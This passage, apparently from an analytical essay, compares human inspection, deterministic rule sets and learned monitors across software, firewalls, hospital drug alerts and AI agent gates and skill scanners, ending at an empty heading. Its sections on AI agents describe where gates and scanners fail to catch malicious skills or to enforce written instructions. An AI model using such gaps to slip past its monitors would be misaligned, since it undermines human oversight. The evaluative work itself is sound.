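Experiments on software inspection are closer to an audit because the participants know they are looking for faults. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) compared code reading with two kinds of testing. The participants were 32 professional programmers from NASA and the Computer Sciences Corporation and 42 advanced students. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults, many of them the original programmers' mistakes. One fault was in a routine that should report whether a list is empty. It checks for a length of at most one, so it also reports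 a list with one item as empty.

The code readers worked out what each part of a program did, combined the parts into a description of the whole and compared it with the specification. Functional testers, who did not see the code, chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and looked for wrong outputs. Structural testers chose inputs that would run every statement in the code, and only then received the specification to check the outputs. Everyone used all three methods, each on a different program.

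The professionals found an average of 5.09 faults per program by reading, 4.47 by functional testing and 3.25 by structural testing. Across the three methods they found about 50% of the faults but believed they had found 75%. One group of students, however, did as well with functional testing as with reading, and another did equally well with all three methods. Basili and Selby also cite an earlier experiment by Hetzel in which readers, using a different reading method, found fewer faults than testers.

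Spreadsheets resemble safety rules in that people who are not programmers write and check them. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three, and the groups reported 83% because they pooled what their members had already found. The meetings found no new errors, and one group left out an error that a member had caught.

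Teamwork helped less than it would have if the readers had missed errors independently. If each of three readers independently misses 37% of errors, all three will miss about 5% (0.37³). Panko's groups missed 17%, which suggests that all three members tended to miss the same errors.

Results for program code can be much worse. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, cites an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals found 23% of the planted faults, the average team of three found 44%, and the best team found 63%.

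Results from students may also apply to auditors, because expertise made little difference in the one spreadsheet experiment that tested it. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) summarises the results. Certified accountants found slightly more errors than other participants. Experienced spreadsheet developers worked faster than beginners but found almost exactly the same share of errors. An auditor who knows the refund business might still do better on a refund rule, because someone can know spreadsheets well without knowing what a particular one should contain.

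Planted errors might also be easier to find than real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) tested this with errors people had made naturally. Inspectors, who did not know whether their spreadsheet contained any errors, found 54 of 97 (56%), close to the rate for planted errors. Software built to check spreadsheets caught about one in 200. But researchers can score only the errors they know about, so this count also leaves out natural errors that nobody has noticed.

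### Noticing a missing rule

The $480 refund got through because the shop had no rule that required a matching order. To find this fault by reading the rules, an auditor has to notice that one is missing. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) estimates that people catch roughly 85% to 99% of slips in spreadsheets, such as typing mistakes, and 40% to 60% of wrong formulas. They catch almost none of the errors in the overall model, such as omissions and wrong requirements.

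Basili and Selby's code readers did far better, finding about 56% of the faults of omission, such as a missing check for duplicate keys, and about 54% of the faults in code that was present. This was probably because they had a specification, which lets a reader take each requirement in turn and look for the code that meets it. But the experiment covered only faults in the code, not in the specification. Comparing the shop's rule with its policy would not reveal the missing rule, because the policy did not require a matching order either.

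Language models that review documents have a similar weakness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied models that check clinical notes against the transcript of a consultation. They took correct notes, then removed a fact from some copies and added or altered one in others. They measured how often a model scored the faulty copy below the correct one. The results for eight judge designs were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the prompt or taking votes did not produce usable detection of missing facts.

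It did help to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A model asked whether anything is missing has no text to examine, but it can check whether the note records a specific fact, such as a penicillin allergy. The best version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission, so it still missed nearly two thirds of them, and it also flagged 6.2% of the correct notes.

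Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. This seems to conflict with Panko's figure of almost none, but physicians know from training what a note should contain. An auditor of safety rules can prepare by listing the known ways that refunds go wrong and checking that the policy has a rule against each. The list has to come from another source, such as investigated losses, because a list copied from the policy will have the same gaps. Even then, it will cover only the kinds of loss that somebody has thought of or suffered.

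People often discover a gap in a rule by watching it fail. *ZORO* (2026) describes a tool that shows programmers which of their rules an AI coding agent has followed, with the evidence. In a study of the tool, 12 users carried 56 rules over from one task to the next. They rewrote 13 of these after the agent had applied them wrongly in the first task, and 12 of the 13 then worked in the second. The users could have read all 13 beforehand, but they changed them only after a failure. The rules were in ordinary language, which a model had to interpret, so some of the failures may have come from the agent rather than the rules.

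### Adding a language model as a second reader

Because Panko's readers tended to miss the same errors, a second reader who makes different mistakes would be especially useful. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) offers some evidence that a language model could be such a reader. The study compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 proposed code changes with reviews written by people. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that the human reviewers had raised, but it also raised many others, of which about 40% were meaningful. A team that used both would find more than either alone, but would have to sort through the other 60% of ChatGPT's extra comments. Stronger models released since then may agree with people more often. The study also covered code quality in general, so the overlap on safety faults could be different.

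Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to whether such help works. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that showed them a model's review upfront to one that waited for questions. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study clearly preferred functional testing because they thought it the most effective method, but they found more faults by reading.

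### The case for inspection

Defenders of inspection can fairly reply that finding half the faults is a good result for a few hours' work. Basili and Selby's professionals found 3.33 faults an hour by reading and about 1.8 an hour with either kind of testing, although the students' rates did not differ between methods. A reader who finds a fault also knows where it is, while a tester who sees a wrong output still has to find the cause. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, concludes that code reading detects the most errors at the lowest cost.

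Testing also misses faults, both when testers choose inputs and when they check outputs. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the inputs that testers chose exposed only 68% of the faults on average, and testers noticed about 70% of those exposed faults. Structural testing was especially weak at finding omissions, because its inputs are chosen to run every statement in the program, and a missing statement cannot be run. In 44% of cases, people using it found no omissions.

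Panko makes a similar argument for inspecting spreadsheets. Choosing inputs that will break a program is a skill that takes weeks to learn, and people tend to pick inputs that confirm what they already believe. The tester must also know the right answer for each input, a difficulty programmers call the oracle problem. Inspection can also start earlier, since people can read written requirements before there is a program to run.

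Reading probably saves less time over testing for a safety gate today. The professionals in 1984 spent nearly three hours on each program and made up their own test inputs, whereas a shop can run its gate on a year of stored refunds in minutes. The oracle problem remains, because someone still has to find out which of those refunds the shop owed. Reading the rule doesn't reveal that either, but an auditor who reads it can see which refunds to investigate first, such as those just under $500.

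## Counts of errors in readable rule sets

If readers miss about half of the faults in logic they inspect, rule sets in daily use should contain many faults. Researchers in several fields have counted errors in real rule sets. Some looked for rules that break accepted practice, and others measured how often a rule set gave the wrong verdict on a test case or a real one.

### Firewalls

A firewall sits between networks and allows or drops traffic according to a list of rules. Each rule names a source, a destination, a service such as email, and an action. Administrators can read the whole list, so firewall rules are an early and widespread example of auditable, deterministic safety rules.

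Companies guard their firewall rule sets closely, because an attacker could use them to find a way in. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, obtained some through AlgoSec, a company he co-founded that sells firewall-auditing software. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Wool checked 37 rule sets from 2000 and 2001 for 12 kinds of error. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the rule sets.

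Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, covering firewalls from two makers and checking for 36 kinds of error. Wool worked as an outside auditor who did not know what each company wanted from its firewall, and so counted only breaches of well-established practice. About 42% of the firewalls admitted Windows file-sharing traffic from outside, which was a common route for worms at the time. Over 60% had a "to any allow any service" rule, which lets some part of the network send any kind of traffic to any destination, even though such a rule takes up one line and its effect is plain to anyone who knows the notation.

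Larger rule sets had more kinds of error. For one maker's firewalls, Wool defined complexity as

FC = (rules × interfaces) + objects,

where an interface is a connection to a separate network and an object is a named set of addresses. For the other maker, FC is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50. The number of error types then followed roughly

errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10.

An FC of 1,000 predicts 14 of the 36 error types, and an FC of 10,000 predicts 22. The median values for the first maker are 79 rules, 4 interfaces and 572 objects. A firewall with those values has an FC of 888 and a predicted 13.6 error types.

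Wool attributes this rise to rule sets becoming too complex for their administrators to manage. But Wool counted each type of error once, however many rules contained it, so part of the rise may occur because a longer rule set has more chances to include at least one example of each type. If that were the whole explanation, replacing one large firewall with several small ones, as Wool recommends, would spread the same errors over more devices without removing any.

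In the first study, firewalls running newer software versions averaged 7.17 errors, compared with 9.63 for older ones, a difference Wool later attributed to safer default settings. The second study counted only errors in rules that administrators had written themselves, and those were equally common in every version.

Wool concedes that the sample was not random. The rule sets came from organisations that wanted an audit and were willing to buy software for it, so they may have been unusually complex and badly configured. Wool also had a commercial interest in the finding. On the other hand, an auditor who knew each company's policy might have found further errors that a generic checklist cannot detect.

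Later independent evidence is thinner. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017), which has no connection with Wool's company, presents a formally verified tool for analysing Linux firewalls. It cites earlier studies to describe errors in firewall rules as a well-studied but unsolved problem. It therefore supports the general picture but does not update Wool's percentages, which describe the firewalls of two decades ago.

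### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and shows a warning if a rule applies, such as one about a drug allergy. American hospitals can test these rules with a simulation run by the Leapfrog Group, a patient-safety organisation. The hospital enters invented patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, into its live system. A clinician then orders drugs that would harm these patients and records whether the system warns or blocks the order. Experts took almost all of these orders from real incidents in which a patient was hurt or died. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals whose systems flag too many of them.

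The score is the share of dangerous orders that set off a correct warning, so it is a catch rate. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, collected ten years of scores from 2,314 hospitals:

| Dangerous orders caught | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
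| Drug the patient is allergic to | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Basic checks look for problems such as allergies, unsafe single doses and interactions between two drugs. Advanced checks need more of the patient's record, such as age, diagnosis or laboratory results. The rules worked best when the danger depended on one recorded fact and worst when it depended on the patient's condition.

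The comparison over time is rough because 157 hospitals took the test in 2009 and 1,812 in 2018. Hospitals also volunteered for the test and could keep the better of two attempts in a year, so Classen and colleagues expect that American hospitals as a whole score lower than these figures suggest. More recent scores average about 75%, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026).

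Co and colleagues also tested where the misses come from by switching on every alert in Medi-Span, a commercial set of drug rules, and running it through one version of the Leapfrog test. It caught 94% of the dangerous orders, while the 358 hospitals that used the same product caught an average of 61.1% in 2017 and 68.8% in 2019. For drugs unsuitable for the patient's age, the full product caught every order and the hospitals averaged 22% in 2018. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals. Co and colleagues conclude that local configuration, through which each hospital decides which alerts its doctors will see, matters much more.

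Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span. Their result leaves out the false alarms that would follow if hospitals switched everything on, so it does not show that hospitals should do that.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) suggests how many errors a readable rule set could contain. In an emergency department in Seoul, the rules produced 39,286 alerts on 374,133 drug orders in under a year. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse compared 382 of these alerts with the patients' records and judged 28 (7.3%) clinically appropriate. Doctors had overridden 92.9% of the 382, and the reviewers thought 92.4% of the doctors' responses were right. But the doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts.

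The 7.3% precision is for 20 alerts that Park and colleagues selected because doctors often overrode them and they were expected to be less relevant, so precision across all alerts was probably higher. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on which alerts were appropriate (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, a hospital with figures close to these has a good reason to switch alerts off, but doing so can lower its catch rate, which is the same trade-off the shop faces when it moves its $500 limit.

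Some faults do not come from that trade-off. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in rules and related tools at several American healthcare organisations. The rules identified drugs using lists, most of which named an ingredient but not how the patient takes it. Cyclosporine, for example, suppresses the immune system when swallowed or injected, and doctors then have to monitor its level in the blood. It also comes as eye drops, but hardly any of the drug reaches the blood that way. One alert required blood monitoring for patients who used only the drops.

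Six of the nine faults caused the software to flag or select patients wrongly, and three prevented alerts from appearing. One of the missing alerts should have prompted doctors to prescribe a beta-blocker, a heart drug, to certain cardiac patients. It did not appear for patients with glaucoma who used timolol eye drops, because timolol is a beta-blocker and was on the list of beta-blockers. Another organisation had the opposite problem, because its software ignored duplicate drugs if the patient took them by different routes. That is sensible for a shampoo and a tablet, but it meant the software gave no warning when a patient already taking a blood thinner by mouth was about to receive another by injection.

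Users' comments exposed three of the false alarms. One doctor overrode the cyclosporine alert with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Users can't comment on an alert that never appears. Wright and colleagues explain how one of the three silent alerts was discovered, but not the other two. The alert was meant to suggest treatment for smokers who were not yet receiving any, and its list of treatments included varenicline. In 2021 a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, and the drug database automatically added it to the list. Smokers who used the spray then appeared to be receiving treatment already, so the alert did not appear for them. One of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked the lists.

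That rule became wrong without anyone editing it, because a new product changed the data behind it. A regression suite from before 2021 would have passed, since none of its patients could have used the spray.

### Exceptions that accumulate

Computer-security teams can deal with false alarms by adding an exception to a rule instead of switching it off. Their detection rules are patterns matched against records of computer activity, such as which program opened which file, and each match raises an alert. When a harmless program keeps matching, someone adds a condition of the form "and not this program".

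Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked these exceptions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. They applied a fixed test to 8,234 revisions of 2,355 rules, counting a revision as adding an exception if the set of conditions under "not" grew while the conditions that trigger the rule did not. Judged against labels that one of them assigned by hand, about 83% of the additions the test reported were genuine, and the test found an estimated 91% of all genuine additions.

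Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. After three years, an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider.

One of these rules raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for handling backup copies of files. Backup software does this routinely, and ransomware does it just before encrypting a disk. Maintainers have added 27 exceptions to the rule, of which 24 are still in force and three were replaced by new spellings of the same exception. In October 2022 they exempted every program in the two standard Program Files folders. According to a comment in the rule, each organisation should replace this exemption with the particular programs it uses. The general exemption was still in the published rule three and a half years later, so any organisation that installs the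 rule unedited exempts every program in those folders.

An auditor who reviewed that change would find an author, a date and a sensible reason. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran do not criticise individual decisions of this kind. They suggest that exceptions persist because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exception stops the alerts that might have prompted its own review. They did not measure this, but it fits the data. When maintainers withdrew an exception, they usually did so within a year. Exceptions to the only rule that covered some method of attack lasted as long as the rest, although the comparison included only 71 such exceptions.

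The figures do not show how many exceptions are mistakes, because that depends on which programs a company runs, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not study any company's network. They could judge from an exception's text how easily an attacker might exploit it. Of the exceptions that name a file path, 64.1% could be satisfied by giving a program the right filename, without special access to the machine. About 12.3% were both this easy to satisfy and broad, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend reviewing those first. Because the rules are readable, reviewers can rank thousands of exceptions by risk without waiting for an attack, though nothing had prompted them to do so in nine years.

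### Written instructions without a matching control

Some safety rules are readable but not deterministic. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often write instructions for it in a text file called CLAUDE.md. The model reads the file and decides how to apply it. Claude Code also has built-in controls, such as permission settings, that can block a command before it runs, whatever the model decides.

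*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how often a written security instruction has a built-in control that could enforce it. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted sentences containing words such as "never" and "must". A language model classified 870 of these as security rules and matched 144 of them, or 16.6%, to a control. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 sentences without seeing the model's answers. When they required a control to cover the whole instruction, the estimate fell to 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%).

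A permission setting can enforce the instruction "do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. No setting can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because the settings recognise only commands and file paths and cannot detect whether a file contains a password. An instruction to publish a package only when cutting a release is also unenforceable, because a setting can block the publishing command but cannot detect whether a release is under way.

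An instruction without a match may still be enforced, since a team can write its own script or check for passwords at a later stage, and Yan did not look for such measures. The files came mostly from recent, little-known projects, and the extraction found only about two thirds of the security rules in them. The finding bears mainly on the execution link. An auditor who reads a CLAUDE.md file will see a list of sensible prohibitions, with nothing to distinguish those that software enforces from those left to the model.

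### Rules compiled from written policies

One way to close that gap is to turn the written policy into deterministic rules automatically. Yu and colleagues did this with NOMOS, the system whose language model at one point blocked the tools customers needed to log in. They also measured how often such faults occur and what the finished rules achieve, so their figures are the most complete for rules that govern AI agents.

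NOMOS splits a policy into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause five times, since its answers vary. Each rule pairs a condition from a fixed vocabulary, such as "the user has confirmed", with the tools it guards. An ordinary program compares the proposals with the descriptions of the available tools and repairs or rejects those that could not work. The rules that survive a majority vote go into the gate. While the agent works, the gate uses facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent cannot unlock a tool by claiming that the user agreed.

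Yu and colleagues applied this to the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The checks found these structural defects among the proposed rules:

| Defect | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the user's confirmation for a lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on information that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
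| Sets a condition that nothing could ever satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The five rounds produced many duplicate proposals, and merging them left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate trial, the team switched off all the checks to see what would reach the gate. In that trial, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

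These checks do not establish that a rule has the same meaning as its clause. While developing the system on a third policy, for a telephone company, Yu and colleagues found a rule that passed every structural check but was backwards. The policy required agents to make sure that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue.

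They caught the error by replaying the rule over recordings of an agent that had worked without a gate. In conversations where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition, attached to a tool that reactivates a phone line, refused none of 44 calls. The replay is a small validation exercise because it compares the rule with work that turned out well. It can show that a rule blocks too much, but it can't detect a missing rule.

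The team then ran agents with and without the gate. They scored every action that changed a booking or an order against a separate set of rules that they had written by hand:

| Actions that broke the policy | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gate, which blocked 226 attempts. Its task completion rate rose from 39.2% without the gate to 47.6% with it, while the retail agent's fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, but neither difference is statistically significant. The share of airline tasks that the agent completed without breaking any scored rule rose clearly, from 32.4% to 47.6%.

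Some of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy. Most of the gate's refusals were for changes the user had not confirmed, and Yu and colleagues required a separate confirmation for each change. If one "yes" may cover several changes announced together, the violation rates without the gate drop to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. The gate still lowers them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

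The hand-written scoring rules also had faults. When the team audited 160 actions, they found three retail violations that the scoring had missed. They added two scoring rules to cover them, and the retail violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the gate had no rule for either of the policy clauses these rules check. The compiler had drawn rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

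Another mistake was in both the gate and the scoring rules. The airline does not let customers change basic-economy flights, but it does let them upgrade the cabin. The gate and the corresponding scoring rule both prohibited upgrades as well. A second rule set is a weak check on the first if both contain the same misunderstanding. When the team used the scoring rules to check the gate's refusals on the recorded airline conversations, all 228 passed. A language model that judged a sample of the refusals against the full policy helped expose at least four wrongly refused upgrades.

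Hand-written gates can also help. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four to an agent on the same airline benchmark, using the small, older model GPT-4o mini. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. They then compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution. A gate on cancellations made 161 refusals, all of them correct. A gate on baggage made 42, of which 40 blocked an action that the reference solution required. Both gates are short, deterministic code that anyone can read, but the difference in their accuracy appeared only when the team checked their refusals.

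### From defects to harm

These studies mainly show that serious errors survive in rules that people are free to read, and sampling bias cannot explain that away. Sampling bias does make it harder to tell from these studies how common such errors are. Estimating the amount of harm from the number of defects is harder still, even with a perfect sample.

Let nᵢ be the number of cases a year in which defect i produces a wrong verdict, qᵢ the probability that nothing else catches the error, and hᵢ the average loss when nothing does. The expected loss in a year is then

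loss = Σ nᵢqᵢhᵢ.

A defect count gives the number of terms in this sum but not their size. If the 30 bad refunds that the $500 rule passed in the invented year averaged $300 and nobody recovered the money, the defect cost the shop $9,000. In a shop whose most expensive item costs $20, 30 bad refunds from the same defect could cost at most $600.

Wool deliberately left out severity to avoid deciding how many medium-risk errors equal one high-risk error, so an open port that no attacker ever finds counts as much as one that admits a worm. In hospitals, a pharmacist may stop a dangerous order that the software missed, which lowers q. However, Classen and colleagues point out that the orders in the Leapfrog test come from cases in which patients were harmed despite a pharmacist's review.

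NOMOS shows that the number of defects in a rule set can be a poor guide to their effects. More than a third of the airline proposals were defective, but the finished gate let through only three violations. In the telephone company's case, a single backwards rule would have interfered with 49 of the 96 successful conversations, because they included a payment request. The violation rates measure how often policy was breached, but they don't estimate how much each breach would harm a customer or the company.

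Hospitals have come closest to measuring actual harm. Classen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which every five-point rise in a hospital's test score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. This is a correlation, and well-run hospitals might have both better alerts and fewer injuries for other reasons. A meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, compared computerized with paper ordering in hospitals. It pooled six studies of injuries and found about half as many with computers (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Most studies in the wider analysis compared a hospital before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. Computerized ordering also eliminates illegible handwriting, so alerts may not account for the whole reduction.

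The hospitals' rules missed between a third and a half of the dangerous test orders during the years that Classen and colleagues studied, but systems with such rules were associated with half as many injuries as paper ordering. A rule set can have many known defects and still be much better than what it replaced. Determining whether it is also better than a learned monitor requires testing both on the same cases.

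## Tests of rules and learned monitors on the same cases

Researchers have compared rules with learned monitors on tools and add-ons for AI agents, and on early warnings of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in hospitals. Another study tested a combination of rules and a learned monitor on drug prescriptions.

### Three judges with the same facts

*ToolGuardian* compares three ways of deciding whether an AI agent may use a tool. One is a set of logic rules. Another is a program that adds up hand-set risk scores, which is also deterministic. The third is a language model, gpt-oss-120b, with the policy in its prompt. All three receive the same list of facts about each tool, for example that it runs shell commands or contacts the network. The test set has eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools, which keep the original descriptions. The researchers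 supplied more evidence in stages and measured how many of the 16 tools each judge got right:

| Evidence | Logic rules | Hand-set scores | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plus operating-system calls | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| Plus behaviour in a mock run | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Plus source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

At 88%, all three judges rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. With the source code, the logic rules and the language model each caught seven malicious tools but also rejected two harmless ones, while the hand-set scores caught all eight but rejected five harmless ones. One harmless tool that both the logic rules and the language model rejected lets an agent control a terminal. The tool is powerful because it can run programs and capture the screen, but it is not malicious.

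Changing the evidence affected the results more than changing the judge, but 16 tools are too few to rank the judges. For a judge that got 14 of 16 correct, the 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 97%, so one judge could be much better than another without the difference showing up in this test.

The researchers also gave the judges 20 scenarios in which an agent uses tools it already has. In one type, each action is acceptable alone but the sequence is not, such as reading customer records and then updating a project on an outside website. All three judges got all 20 right. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, that result would be compatible with an error rate of almost 14%, since 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so they were not a random sample. NOMOS has shown that a rule set and its answer key can share a mistake when the same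 people write both.

Written policy also affected the language model's accuracy. Without the explicit rules in its prompt, the model got 15 of the 20 scenarios right. The scoring program got 16 right after the researchers removed its rules about sequences of actions. The program was still deterministic, which illustrates the researchers' warning that determinism does not ensure correctness.

### Scanners for agent skills

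A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to carry out a particular task. People publish skills on public hubs, and some of these skills contain instructions or code meant to harm the user. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Two of the scanners can work with fixed rules alone or with a language model added. Wherever a scanner used a language model, the team tried three different ones, so the table gives a range:

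| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skillspector | Rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and language model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| skillspector | Rules and language model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| skill-vetter | Language model | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |
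| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |

ClawHub-Mod, the set of rules that the hub ClawHub built for itself, flagged no harmless skills but missed more than nine in ten malicious ones. The other three sets of rules all caught a smaller share of malicious skills and flagged a larger share of harmless ones than skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6, which caught 93.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. This took 78 seconds and cost about a tenth of a US cent per skill.

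Yang and colleagues then read the scanners' reports and logs to find out why they had missed malicious skills. Leaving out mislabelled skills and a few special cases, scanners that used only rules had failed to recognise the harmful content in about 84% of their misses. Scanners with a language model had recognised it in about 78% of theirs but let the skill through, because they rated the danger too low or dismissed the finding at a later review step. (A skill counts once for each scanner and model that missed it.)

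To fix these failures, someone has to write new patterns for the rules, whereas the language-model scanners need a better way to turn findings into verdicts. Blocking skills for milder findings would also block many harmless ones. In skillscan-security, one type of finding that is too mild to block a skill appeared in 48.3% of malicious skills but also in 29.3% of harmless ones.

Rules and language models raised false alarms for similar reasons. About 36% of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to passwords or local data, usually during ordinary work. For example, a skill that makes phone calls for its user was blocked because it sends an access key to the phone service that issued the key.

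Combining rules with a language model can raise or lower the false-alarm rate. In skill-scanner, the model can add findings but cannot remove the rules' findings, so the false-alarm rate could only rise. In skillspector, the model can also dismiss the rules' findings. With two of the three models, this reduced the false-alarm rate from 17.3% to 7.0% and 10.3%, but the models also dismissed some correct findings, letting through malicious skills that the rules alone had blocked.

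### A prescription checker that combines both

Hospitals can combine rules with a learned monitor by raising an alert whenever either one flags a problem. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on prescriptions for anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. The system has 44 rules that check a prescription against details such as the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and 1,129 rules that check for dangerous combinations with other drugs. A classifier, trained mainly on 75,200 prescriptions from one Korean hospital, estimates whether a pharmacist would need to intervene. Pharmacists had intervened in 812 of those prescriptions.

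The team tested the finished system at the same hospital (A) and at two others (B and C). At least two pharmacists reviewed every prescription to decide which ones needed an intervention:

| Hospital | Prescriptions | Needed intervention | Alerts | From rules | From classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 12 | 88 | 67 | 23 |
| B | 966 | 82 | 310 | 199 | 122 |
| C, September | 417 | 22 | 117 | 108 | 10 |
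| C, December | 31 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Some alerts came from both parts. The system flagged all 120 prescriptions that needed an intervention. If these were a random sample of such prescriptions, the 3/n bound would put the miss rate below 2.5%. But each test covered only one to five days, and the system flags a prescription if either part raises an alert, which makes a high catch rate easier to reach. The system flagged between 19% and 32% of all prescriptions, and only 13.6% of its alerts at hospital A and 26.5% at hospital B led to an intervention.

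Jeong and colleagues report how many alerts the rules and the classifier each produced but not how many errors each caught, so it is mostly unclear how much each contributed. The rules' contribution is clear only in the December test, where they flagged all seven prescriptions with alerts and so would have caught all four errors without the classifier. Four errors are too few to support a general conclusion.

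The study also found problems with the rules' input data. The correct dose of some anticoagulants depends on why the patient takes them, and the system infers the reason from diagnoses and other records. At hospital A, its inference matched the documented reason for 252 of 284 prescriptions (88.7%). In an earlier pilot, the rules had sometimes used outdated laboratory results, and the team revised nine rules and added six before the main tests.

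### Readable sepsis scores and a learned one

Doctors have long used simple scores to recognise sepsis. One of them, SIRS, flags a patient who meets at least two criteria based on temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, sells a learned alternative that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, compared the original version of Epic's model with SIRS and two other readable scores on 60,507 admissions to five hospitals in North Carolina:

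| Score | Sepsis cases caught | Other patients flagged | Sepsis cases flagged before doctors acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, threshold 8 | 85% | 27% | 19.7% |
| SIRS | 95% | 58% | 43.3% |
| qSOFA | 83% | 31% | 24.8% |
| SOFA | 97% | 57% | 37.3% |

In the first two columns of figures, which cover the whole hospital stay, Epic's model did better. It caught slightly more cases than qSOFA, with fewer false alarms. With its threshold lowered to 5, it caught 95% of cases, the same as SIRS, but flagged 47% of the other patients, while SIRS flagged 58%.

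However, an alert is much less useful after a doctor has ordered antibiotics or a blood culture. The last column leaves out COVID-19 cases and counts only alerts at least 15 minutes before the first such order. By that count, SIRS flagged more than twice as many cases as Epic's model. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so its score rose once a doctor suspected an infection, and its figures for the whole hospital stay partly reflect the doctor's judgement.

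SIRS's lead in the last column is probably exaggerated. SIRS flags 58% of patients without sepsis, so it will also flag many patients with sepsis early by chance. Four of the five hospitals also used SIRS alerts in their emergency departments, and some of those alerts may have prompted the orders, which would make SIRS look earlier than the doctors. In their main comparison, Schertz and colleagues measured timing with Epic's model at a threshold of 8, and a lower threshold would have made it flag patients sooner.

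### Where the comparisons agree and conflict

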